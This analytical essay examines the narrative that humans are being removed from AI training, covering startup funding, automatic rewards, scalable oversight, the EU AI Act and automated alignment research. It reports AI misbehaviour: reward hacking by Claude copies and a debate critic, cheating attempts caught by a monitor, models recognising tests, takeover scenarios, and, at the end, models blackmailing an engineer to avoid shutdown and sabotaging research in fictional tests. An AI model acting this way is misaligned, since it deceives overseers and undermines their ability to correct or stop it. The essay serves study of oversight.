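If the plan works, Ineffable will train its agent without demonstrations, comparisons or even pretraining text. But Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", which someone will have to build. SiliconANGLE reports that the company will put its models in simulations where they can learn from one another. A simulated engineering workshop has no ready-made goal like winning at Go, so the researchers will have to decide, for example, whether a lighter bridge is better than a cheaper one.

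Ineffable has also hired people who have seen human data help. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, September 2026) reported that three of the six worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the *StarCraft II* system that was far weaker when its developers left out human games. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led reinforcement learning on that project and will lead it at Ineffable. The team should know how hard it is for an agent to explore a complicated world from a random start.

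### The UK government's stake

The British government invested in Ineffable through its Sovereign AI Fund, which launched in April 2026 with £500 million to support British AI companies. The government's press release, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, contrasts Ineffable's algorithms with "simply copying what humans already know". The fund's own announcement (Sovereign AI, 2026) describes systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data".

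The contrast is much too simple, because a language model trained with verifiable rewards already does more than copy. Silver and Sutton were more careful on this point in their own essay.

The government's other reasons would apply equally to a company with the opposite plan. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called the fund a "bet on Britain" and wanted the country to be an "AI maker". Sovereign AI has also invested in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and has given six other start-ups access to public supercomputers. The visible link between these companies is that they are based in Britain, whatever their views on human data.

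The public money is also a small part of the round. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, invested $20 million and stressed the value of keeping strategically important companies in the UK. The government won't disclose the Sovereign AI Fund's contribution. According to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*, the fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company. A £10 million investment would bring the public total to about 3% of the $1.1 billion. Sovereign AI also offers supercomputer access and help with visas, which could be worth more than its investment to a company that needs computing power and foreign researchers.

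### Oak Lab, and companies that keep people involved

Three months after Silver's round, Sutton started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the video game programmer John Carmack, to do so. According to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026), the company's algorithms learn from experience as it happens, without storing or replaying data. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Nichols gives no funding figure.

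Silver and Sutton wrote the essay together, but their companies have different plans. Sutton thinks current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas", according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Silver's company, Ineffable, plans to scale up reinforcement learning, and in June it arranged to use Google Cloud's Vera Rubin processors, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). An investor persuaded that human data is a dead end would still have to choose between paying for a very large amount of computing and funding an attempt to make it unnecessary.

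Investors have also backed companies that want to keep people involved. The start-up humans& raised $480 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4.48 billion. *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) reports that the company wants AI to strengthen people's contribution at work, not replace them. Keeping people in jobs does not necessarily mean keeping them in training, since a company could train a collaborative assistant entirely with automatic rewards.

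Other start-ups supply human input for training. Alterra Labs raised $12.5 million for medical training environments. Its founder left medical school in the final year to help developers teach models better clinical judgment, according to *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round* (Shao, 2026). In Paris, OOAK sells AI laboratories real company records for training agents. It reported passing $100 million in annualised revenue after raising only $3.7 million (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*).

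| Company | What it offers or wants to build | Funding | Position on human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | A system that discovers knowledge from experience | $1.1 billion | No human training data |
| Oak Lab | Agents that never stop learning | No figure at launch | Experience in place of large datasets |
| humans& | Tools for working with people | $480 million | Keeps people in the work |
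| Mercor | Training data from experts | $750 million in its latest round | Sells it |
| Alterra Labs | Medical training environments | $12.5 million | Builds clinical judgment into training |
| OOAK | Company records for training agents | $3.7 million | Sells traces of people's past work |

The last four together raised about $1.25 billion in these rounds, slightly more than Ineffable. Six companies are not a representative sample, and Mercor had large revenues to show investors, while Ineffable was just starting. Still, nothing in these figures indicates that the removal narrative has made it hard to raise money for human involvement.

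Nvidia and Google backed both sides by investing in Ineffable and humans&. *Humans& Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026) lists Nvidia and Google's venture arm, GV, among the backers of humans&. Nvidia sells the processors that AI companies train on and Google rents them out, so both can gain from a start-up's growth without taking a view on human data.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

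Sociologists have studied how promises about technology can affect research before anyone knows whether they are true. In a review of this work, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue that expectations attract money, help people coordinate and give them roles to fill. Moore's law is a familiar example. Chipmakers expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling every couple of years, and each invested to keep up because it expected its competitors to do the same. Their spending helped make the prediction come true.

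Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the review, described how researchers promise a result to win support and then have to deliver it once others accept the promise. With Arie Rip, he studied membrane technology, the use of thin materials to separate mixtures. The label "membrane technology" brought together scientists' work on several separate problems, which gave policymakers something to fund and researchers a field to belong to. Anyone who accepted money under that label then had a reason to present their work as part of the field.

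Ineffable's first year follows this pattern fairly closely. The promise came from the 2025 essay, with AlphaGo's history as evidence that it could come true. In 2026 investors and officials repeated it, often in the same words. "Superlearner" appears in statements from Sequoia, Index, EQT and the British Business Bank. They probably took the word from the company, so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent judgments.

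The money then gave Silver's team time to work without having to sell anything immediately, which Borup and colleagues would call a protected space for an uncertain technology. The computing deal in June and the senior hires in September followed, and each commitment makes it more expensive to change direction.

The phrase "no pre-training" shows the obligation most clearly. Ineffable's investors have publicly described the absence of human data as the point of the company. If its researchers found in 2028 that a small library of human examples would save them two years, they could still use it, but they would have to explain why, which researchers at most laboratories would not have to do. DeepSeek faced a milder version of this choice with R1-Zero and put some human data back for the released model because its customers wanted readable answers.

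The theory fits less well beyond the company. Huang and Lin call the investment "genuinely contrarian" and praise Silver for ignoring the consensus. Lightspeed, which invested in the same round, calls it the next logical step. Both descriptions can help raise money, since investors like to be both early and right. But most of the field still rejects the promise, so it can't be under much obligation to act on it.

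The story does have influential supporters. When Sutton and Javed appeared on Sequoia Capital's podcast, Huang, who interviewed them with Lin, called *The Bitter Lesson* "the bible of the field". People who control large sums evidently know the essay and take it seriously.

### Cheap rewards as the rival explanation

Automatic rewards are cheap and fast, which gave most laboratories a simpler reason to work on them, independent of AlphaGo's example. During R1-Zero's training, a program graded about 5.3 million answers. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, so judging those answers by hand would have cost over $5 million, and expensive processors would have had to wait for the results.

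The timing favours this explanation too. The narrative was already well developed in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero appeared, and *The Bitter Lesson* followed in 2019. Yet OpenAI then hired contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, and the method spread because it worked. If the story had been guiding research, researchers should have been removing people from language model training during those years. Enthusiasm for automatic rewards grew after *Tülu 3* and *DeepSeek-R1* showed good results with them.

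A story can still influence which experiments researchers try. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human-written reasoning tied models to human ways of thinking, and they trained R1-Zero partly to test this. A team without that suspicion might never have tried training without human demonstrations. On this view, the story played a legitimate role by suggesting an experiment, and people were persuaded by the result.

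The cheapest approach is usually also the one that fits the story, so the informative cases are those, like Ineffable, where the two differ. Human text is abundant, and starting from it is almost certainly cheaper than having an agent rediscover language through trial and error. A company that cared only about cost would use it. Silver's team plans not to because they think it limits what a system can discover, so their spending is based on an idea rather than on cost alone. Whether that idea is a sound argument or just a good story depends on how they respond to evidence. If human examples help in their own experiments and they still refuse to use them, they are probably following the story.

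Researchers could run a more controlled test by sending peer reviewers two versions of a paper with identical methods, costs and results. One abstract would emphasise that nobody labelled the model's answers, and the other would emphasise that experts wrote a reusable set of problems. If reviewers consistently scored the first version higher, the preference would have to come from the story. If they scored both about the same, cost and performance would better explain any rise in papers using these methods.

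### What should a count of papers measure?

Counting publications could show whether research priorities have changed, but searching for the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" would exaggerate any increase. Lambert and colleagues introduced the term in late 2024, so the search would miss earlier papers that rewarded programs for passing tests.

A better count would take a random sample of post-training papers from each month between 2023 and 2026. Readers who didn't know the dates would record which of the five kinds of human input each paper studied, and whether its abstract presented using less of any kind as a benefit. They would also record the paper's subject area, because a rise in the use of automatic rewards in mathematics means something different from a rise in their use in medicine.

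The results should include shares as well as totals. In an invented example, the field publishes 1,000 papers on post-training in 2024, 200 of them about the quality of human feedback, and 4,000 in 2026, 400 of them on that subject. Research on human feedback has doubled while its share of the field has fallen from 20% to 10%. Someone looking for a paper on how to train raters has more to read, but a student choosing a thesis topic might reasonably conclude that the subject is going out of fashion.

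January 2025 is the natural dividing line because DeepSeek released R1 that month. But R1 gave researchers a result, a method they could copy and a striking claim about human reasoning all at once, so a later jump in abstracts praising the removal of people could be due to either the story or the technical success. Evidence for the story's influence would be stronger if the praise had begun months earlier, before the good results. It would also be stronger if the praise spread through subjects where automatic rewards worked badly.

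Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used a related approach in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and noted what each presented as valuable. Performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty were among the most common values. Only 15% of the papers connected the work to a social need, and 1% discussed possible harms.

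Their sample ends before RLHF became common in language models, but it suggests part of why the removal narrative is appealing. Researchers can present a method that needs fewer labels as more efficient, and if it also scores higher, it has two qualities that reviewers already value. A study showing that raters disagree for good reasons may not raise any score. Researchers could therefore move away from human feedback because papers on reducing it are easier to publish, even if no one believes that people should be removed.

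### Tasks without a check, and raters who disagree

Work from 2026 does not support the concern that research might follow automatic rewards and neglect tasks whose answers no program can check, such as explaining the ferritin result. DeepSeek used rubrics for such tasks in V4, and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* was about using experts' written comments where no check exists. Alterra's investors are paying for training in clinical judgment. Now that models do so well in mathematics and programming, developers have strong commercial reasons to work on everything else.

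Much of this work tries to make human judgment reusable by turning it into criteria a model can apply. This works well when human judgment is scarce, but less well when people disagree. Suppose ten doctors are writing a criterion about reassuring the patient with low iron. Six would give an answer 4 points for reassurance, because frightened patients may avoid follow-up tests. The other four would deduct 6 points, because a reassured patient may not bother with the tests. The average is zero, so the model receives the same reward whether or not it reassures her, and someone reading the finished rubric would think the doctors had no opinion.

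Researchers have measured disagreement since at least InstructGPT. HealthBench measured it among physicians, but mainly to judge the automatic grader. Paying for more physicians would make the average more precise, but the average could still be zero. The developer would need to find out why the physicians disagree, perhaps by asking which patients each had in mind, and then decide whether the model should ask the patient how worried she is before it answers.

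## What does the story lead people to expect of human oversight?

After the ten doctors agree on how a model should reassure a patient with low iron, someone still has to notice if the model frightens her anyway, and someone needs the power to take it out of service. A developer who stops using human labels in training may still employ people for both jobs. The story makes this easy to miss because "removing humans" could refer to at least three roles: labeling training data, monitoring the model and withdrawing it.

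People *supply data* when they write demonstrations, comparisons or problems for a model to learn from. They *judge outputs* when they decide whether what a model has done is good. They *hold authority* when they can correct the model, overrule it or switch it off. Someone who compares two answers for RLHF is both judging outputs and supplying data, which helps explain why the roles are easy to confuse.

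### Data, judgment and authority

The agent that books appointments at a clinic could be trained without human demonstrations or comparisons, with only a program checking its work. The clinic's manager would keep the same authority over it, and could still cancel an appointment it makes, restrict it to routine visits or switch it off. Katya, by contrast, the writer who drew up ideal answers and criteria through Mercor, supplied both data and judgment, but she didn't know whose model she was training and had no way to stop it.

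Authority depends much more on judging the model's work. Suppose a model answers 2,000 patient messages a month for the clinic and makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. A doctor who reads 100 answers at random and recognises every mistake has a 63% chance of finding at least one, while a doctor who reads ten has a 10% chance. The clinic can withdraw the model either way, but if its doctor reads only ten answers, the staff probably won't learn that they should.

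The philosopher Jovana Davidovic describes a military version of this problem in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). In her hypothetical example, a commander tells an AI agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent decides which sensors to consult and how far to trust each, then names a truck because three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing. The commander still decides what to do, but the agent has already chosen what evidence to gather and interpreted it, so the commander's approval adds little independent judgment. Davidovic concludes that such agents are incompatible with the human judgment that international proposals on military AI call for. She notes that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using language models this way.

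The doctor's and the commander's problems don't depend on how the developer trained the model. Once a model is in use, people may read its output carefully or not at all, whether it was trained on a million human comparisons or graded only by programs.

### Why might less human judgment be safer?

A serious safety argument for taking people out of grading starts from the fact that people can't reliably grade work beyond their own ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, and was assigned the false one half the time. The judges, who were not experts, chose correctly 51% of the time before hearing the argument and 49% afterwards. Researchers call this arrangement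 *consultancy* and use it to simulate the feedback in RLHF. A reward model trained on such verdicts would learn very little about which statements are true, though it might learn a good deal about which arguments persuade people.

Raters also like flattery, which has no effect on a program that looks for 735. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which chatbots endorsed users more often than human judges did in the same situations, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering chatbots. A frightened patient may well give the highest rating to an answer that tells her low ferritin is nothing to worry about.

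Rule-based rewards may also be harder to game than learned ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. In some runs, a weaker Gemini model read each solution and voted on whether it was correct. In others, a program compared the final answer with the right one. With the model as judge, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell, because the model in training had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The trained model's best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the model as judge and 77.3% with the program.

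This supports DeepSeek's decision to avoid learned rewards for R1-Zero's reasoning, but the comparison was between a program and an AI judge, with no human raters. One finding favours the judge, since the gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones was larger with the program. A correct rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the right general lesson from it.

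Silver and Sutton claim further safety benefits for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent could notice that its behaviour was causing distress and behave differently. Developers could also correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error, for instance by adjusting a paperclip-making system's goals before it uses up the Earth's resources. Having to run physical experiments, which take time, might also slow down an AI that was improving itself. The first two benefits still depend on people realising that something is wrong.

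These are good reasons to stop asking people for judgments they can't make, but not to give up the power to stop a system. The removal story can make an argument about who should grade a system sound like an argument about who should control it.

### When the score goes up and nobody checks

Models game automatic rewards too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of Claude studied how a weak model could teach a stronger one, and received an automatic score for each idea. On mathematics tasks, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the teaching and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a task of predicting whether code was correct, a copy ran the code against some tests and read off the result. Both tricks could earn a high score without showing anything about how a weak model could teach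 a stronger one. People inspected the methods, found the tricks and disqualified the entries.

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, gave a much broader warning in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

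A human rating is also a score, so this is not an argument for bringing back human raters. If the goal is a patient's approval, false reassurance can be the best way to get it. Better graders would help for a while. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises Christiano as expecting them, along with fixes for known tricks, to work for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

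Christiano also questions whether formal authority would be enough. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not know whether the government was containing a dangerous system or abusing its power. He adds that models can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which makes evaluating them before release less reliable. His forecast of the timing could be wrong, but models' ability to recognise tests is a problem either way.

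### Do overseers lose the ability to oversee?

Even a system that works well can weaken human oversight. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over, so they are least prepared in the rare emergencies when they are most needed.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. Someone supervising a programming agent may have to approve many steps in a row and gradually stop reading them. If the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains on them, the next model may learn to write confident, simple summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then pay even less attention, and their approvals become a worse guide for training. On this account, human feedback can make a model harder to supervise. This is a problem for the removal narrative's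 critics, because keeping exhausted people in the training process could make oversight worse.

One objection to the paper is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they must authorise an agent's actions while it is still working, which demands more attention. Models are also changing too quickly for people to get used to them. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface prevents fatigue over a long shift.

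The last objection is that training on human preferences will eventually produce systems aligned well enough not to need vigilant supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that tired raters would reward the qualities that make supervision ineffective.

Their case that people become inattentive is stronger than their case that people suffer a lasting loss of skill. They cite a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but Margondai and colleagues point out that it had only 54 participants and that other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. The best-known medical evidence is also uncertain. After clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. But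 the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure didn't fall significantly.

Calculators give some reason for optimism. According to Margondai and colleagues, reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that they improved pupils' mathematical skills. But a pupil using a calculator still decides what to calculate, while a language model can make that decision as well as do the arithmetic. Aviation may be a closer parallel. Automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, the skills a supervisor needs.

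Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies. Reviewers could record their own opinion before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the task without help. Organisations could plant known errors to check whether anyone catches them. A clinic might slip an answer with an obvious mistake about iron tablets into the doctor's weekly sample, and give the doctor a break if the mistake goes unnoticed. These ideas seem sensible, but most require more human work, which is what many organisations buy agents to avoid.

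### When training and use are the same thing

Silver and Sutton concede that the agents they propose, which pursue long-term goals over extended periods, will by default leave "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". They add that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

The admission matters because Silver and Sutton's agents would never finish training. With today's usual methods, a developer can remove people from training and a clinic can still put a doctor in charge of the finished model. An agent that learns throughout its life is still training while it treats patients, so the two decisions are harder to separate. A doctor who approves an agent on Monday may be responsible for a somewhat different one by Friday. Their plan to steer a lot of learning with a little feedback could still work, but someone would have to check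 the agent often enough to give that feedback in time.

### Keeping authority with less labour

*Scalable oversight* is research into how people could supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't judge unaided. Saving human labour is part of both this research and the removal narrative, but the research is meant to give people's decisions more influence, much as *Constitutional AI* aimed to make human supervision more effective.

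*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes two of the main ideas, which date from 2018. In iterated amplification, people build a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model judges between them. Early results were encouraging but uneven. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts a 2022 study in which people working with models answered questions better than either did alone. Researchers later trained strong models on weak models' labels to see whether the strong models could outperform the weak ones. Debate helped judges when only the debaters could read a text, but when everyone had the same information, it did not consistently beat letting judges answer for themselves.

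Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with human judges, studying 507 people and several models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements on subjects such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after the exchange.

| Judge | Arrangement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
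| One person | Consultancy | 51 | 49 |
| One person | Debate | 41 | 58 |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 46 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85 | 79 |

A debate raised human judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points, but only to modestly above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The judges started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the subject. Groups did better, which suggests that several non-experts might supervise a model more reliably than one.

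Carro and colleagues conclude that the mixed results for models cast doubt on fully automated training and control. This is a fair warning that debate may not improve an AI judge, although Claude Sonnet 4's fall in accuracy could be due to chance. But both models in the table were more accurate than the people at every point, though the models, unlike the people, had not been given false beliefs to overcome. The results therefore don't show that a developer should replace an AI judge with an untrained person.

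In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no real difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge checked its claims. In the pairings without a benefit, the judge tended to treat the critic's objection as evidence in itself, and checked less than it did without a critic. A doctor reviewing the ferritin answer could make the same mistake by accepting a critic's remark that it was "medically accurate" without reading the answer.

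A single critique was about as useful as a longer exchange, and it takes less of the judge's time. Debate may not be the best format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that having models work together to resolve a disagreement led to more accurate judgments than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

These experiments measured judgments. Kenton and colleagues went further and used debate to train a model. One copy of the Gemini model solved a problem, another criticised the solution, and the weaker judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, so debate closed this much of the gap between the judge without a critic and the program with the answers:

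$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Accuracy stayed near its best as training went on, whereas without the critic it fell. This is the more useful result, because a developer training a model to explain blood tests has no answer key to show when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers noticed and limited each criticism to between 50 and 150 words, though this also prevented detailed points. No person judged a solution in this experiment, but people still had to discover the judge's bias and change the rules.

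Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied whether supervision could work as a chain, with a trusted model checking a stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 90% of the time works 73% of the time. They estimated the chance of success when the final system is 400 Elo points ahead of the first supervisor, a lead that would give a chess player an expected score of about 91%. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the hidden-identity game Mafia, 10.0% for finding deliberate faults in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The games are simplified and the models tested are now old, but even the best figure is far below what anyone would accept for an aircraft safety system, and success became less likely with stronger systems.

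The idea that AI needs less supervision has some theoretical support. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent and a person can minimize oversight without losing safety guarantees. But most of the practical evidence comes from weak models standing in for people. Even when a weak model successfully supervises a strong one, people keep meaningful authority only if they can tell whether the weak model is doing its job.

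### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal promise of human oversight. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The supplier must enable them to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

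Article 14 doesn't specify who should supply or judge training data. A developer could train a high-risk system entirely with automatic rewards and comply, as long as the people using it could supervise it properly. Buying a million human comparisons would not satisfy the requirement if nobody could override the finished system. Other parts of the Act also apply to developers, but Article 14 is about people's judgment and authority when the system is in use.

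The law partly recognises Bainbridge's problem, since it requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Awareness may not help much if the doctor has to approve 300 answers in a morning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

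None of this applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. The *Article 14* page of an online guide to the Act lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Anthropic's plans to automate alignment research

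Anthropic's plans concern the people who make models safe. The company has been testing how much *alignment research* Claude can do, meaning research on how to make AI systems do what people intend.

In the April 2026 experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's guidance. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

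$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

If the weak teacher scores 60 and the strong model reaches 75 with that teacher, but could reach 80 with perfect training, the result is 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. In five more days, the copies of Claude reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on programming, but it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. The company concluded that "human oversight remains essential".

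By August, Anthropic was reporting better results. Claude worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original test scores and a perfect score. On deception it averaged 85%, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers, although they could not test and revise their proposals. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% in the released version.

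Anthropic suggests that once Claude is better at this research than the best people, it might directly align its own stronger successors, and that automating this part of training could become practical soon. People would still decide what counts as good behaviour, for example in a model specification, and whether to release the model. But much of the judging in between would be automatic. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 records of the research, which Opus 4.8 had also carried out, for cheating. It found attempts in 39 of them (2.4%). The company thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the model's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, and warns that this might not be true of future models.

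Whether a person can responsibly approve the finished model depends on how much of this someone can verify. Reading all 1,600 records might take a team several weeks, but the team could check a random sample, or plant some fake cheating to find out how much the monitor misses. Either would take far less human labour than doing the research by hand, and would give the person who approves the release better grounds for doing so.

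### Has the story changed what people expect?

No direct evidence shows that the removal narrative has changed what people expect of oversight, and the law and Anthropic's plans both have simpler explanations. The EU wants people to be able to supervise high-risk systems because those systems could damage health, safety or basic rights. Its 2026 amendment delayed this requirement, but the Commission's text shows no change to the wording of Article 14. Lawmakers could easily have used the amendment to weaken the article if the history of training had convinced them that people were becoming unnecessary.

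Anthropic's stated reason for automating alignment research is a shortage of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the April experiment, that progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that there are more promising ideas than people to pursue them. A laboratory short of researchers would want to automate the work even without the example of AlphaGo Zero.

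The belief that oversight is becoming obsolete doesn't depend on the removal narrative either. Mitchell and colleagues respond to a version of it in which people can eventually relax their supervision because *human* feedback will have made models trustworthy. Someone who holds this view can expect humans to have less authority in future while wanting plenty of human data now.

The story might still affect people who know less about training than lawmakers and researchers do. A hospital manager who read the phrase "without human intervention" in *Absolute Zero*, for example, could easily take it to mean that nobody can intervene. To test this, researchers could describe the same booking agent, with the same stop button, to two groups of managers. They would tell one group that no human had labelled the agent's training data, and the other that specialists had built its tests. They would then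 ask both groups whether staff could overrule the agent and how often someone should check its work. If the first group expected staff to have less control, or suggested fewer checks, the wording would have changed their expectations of oversight.

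## What other histories of the same methods have been told?

Writers have told other histories of the same methods, and four of them compete with the story that humans are being removed from AI training. In *relocation*, human judgment moves from one part of training to another. In *accumulation*, developers keep adding methods and seldom drop any. In *alternation*, the field swings between learning from people and learning in simulated worlds. In *participation*, training improves as more people get a say in how models behave.

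Few of the people behind these accounts set out to write a history, and the participation account describes what its supporters hope for as much as what has happened. But each account explains facts that the removal narrative explains poorly.

### Relocation: from labels to written standards

Brooks gave an early version of this account in his reply to *The Bitter Lesson*, where he argued that celebrated learning systems had only moved the human work elsewhere. Margondai and colleagues want human work in general to shift in a similar way, towards specifying and checking. The best evidence that human work has moved within AI training is the long documents in which companies now set out how their models should behave.

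The constitution in *Constitutional AI* was a short list of principles. Its successor, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a small book, and Willison (2026) puts it at more than 35,000 tokens. Anthropic, quoted by Vice, explained the change by saying that a model needs to understand why the company wants it to behave in certain ways.

Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more predictable than judgment and make violations easier to spot. They still generally prefer judgment, because a rule can fail in situations its writers did not foresee, and a narrow rule may teach a broader lesson than intended. A model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. In the case of the ferritin question, a rule to recommend a doctor suits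 most patients but is useless to a doctor drafting a leaflet about low iron. A model that had learned the reason for the rule, which is that somebody has to find the cause of the low iron, could tell the two cases apart.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from the company, developers and users. A few hard rules override everything else, and most of the other guidance is made up of defaults that users and developers can change. Askell and colleagues name Claude as the constitution's main audience, while OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people, so that they can tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug.

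In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy, although the change sounds like a step towards Anthropic's approach. He thinks the Spec still consists of rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character, and that the contrast may even have grown.

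OpenAI gives a good reason to expect such documents to remain in use as AI improves. In mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules, but it does not determine how to trade one value against another. A more capable model will be better at arithmetic and at predicting how a patient will react to an explanation, but neither skill establishes how much accuracy it may give up to comfort her.

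The same post also gives an example that fits the removal narrative. The Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering questions that required calculation. OpenAI says its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning, so later training made advice that people had written unnecessary. Written standards evidently include some temporary help for weak models as well as choices that greater capability will not settle.

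### What did "Teaching Claude Why" test?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public evidence that a written standard can achieve things in training that examples alone do not. The researchers wanted to fix the way Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model that was about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option in 22% of cases on average.

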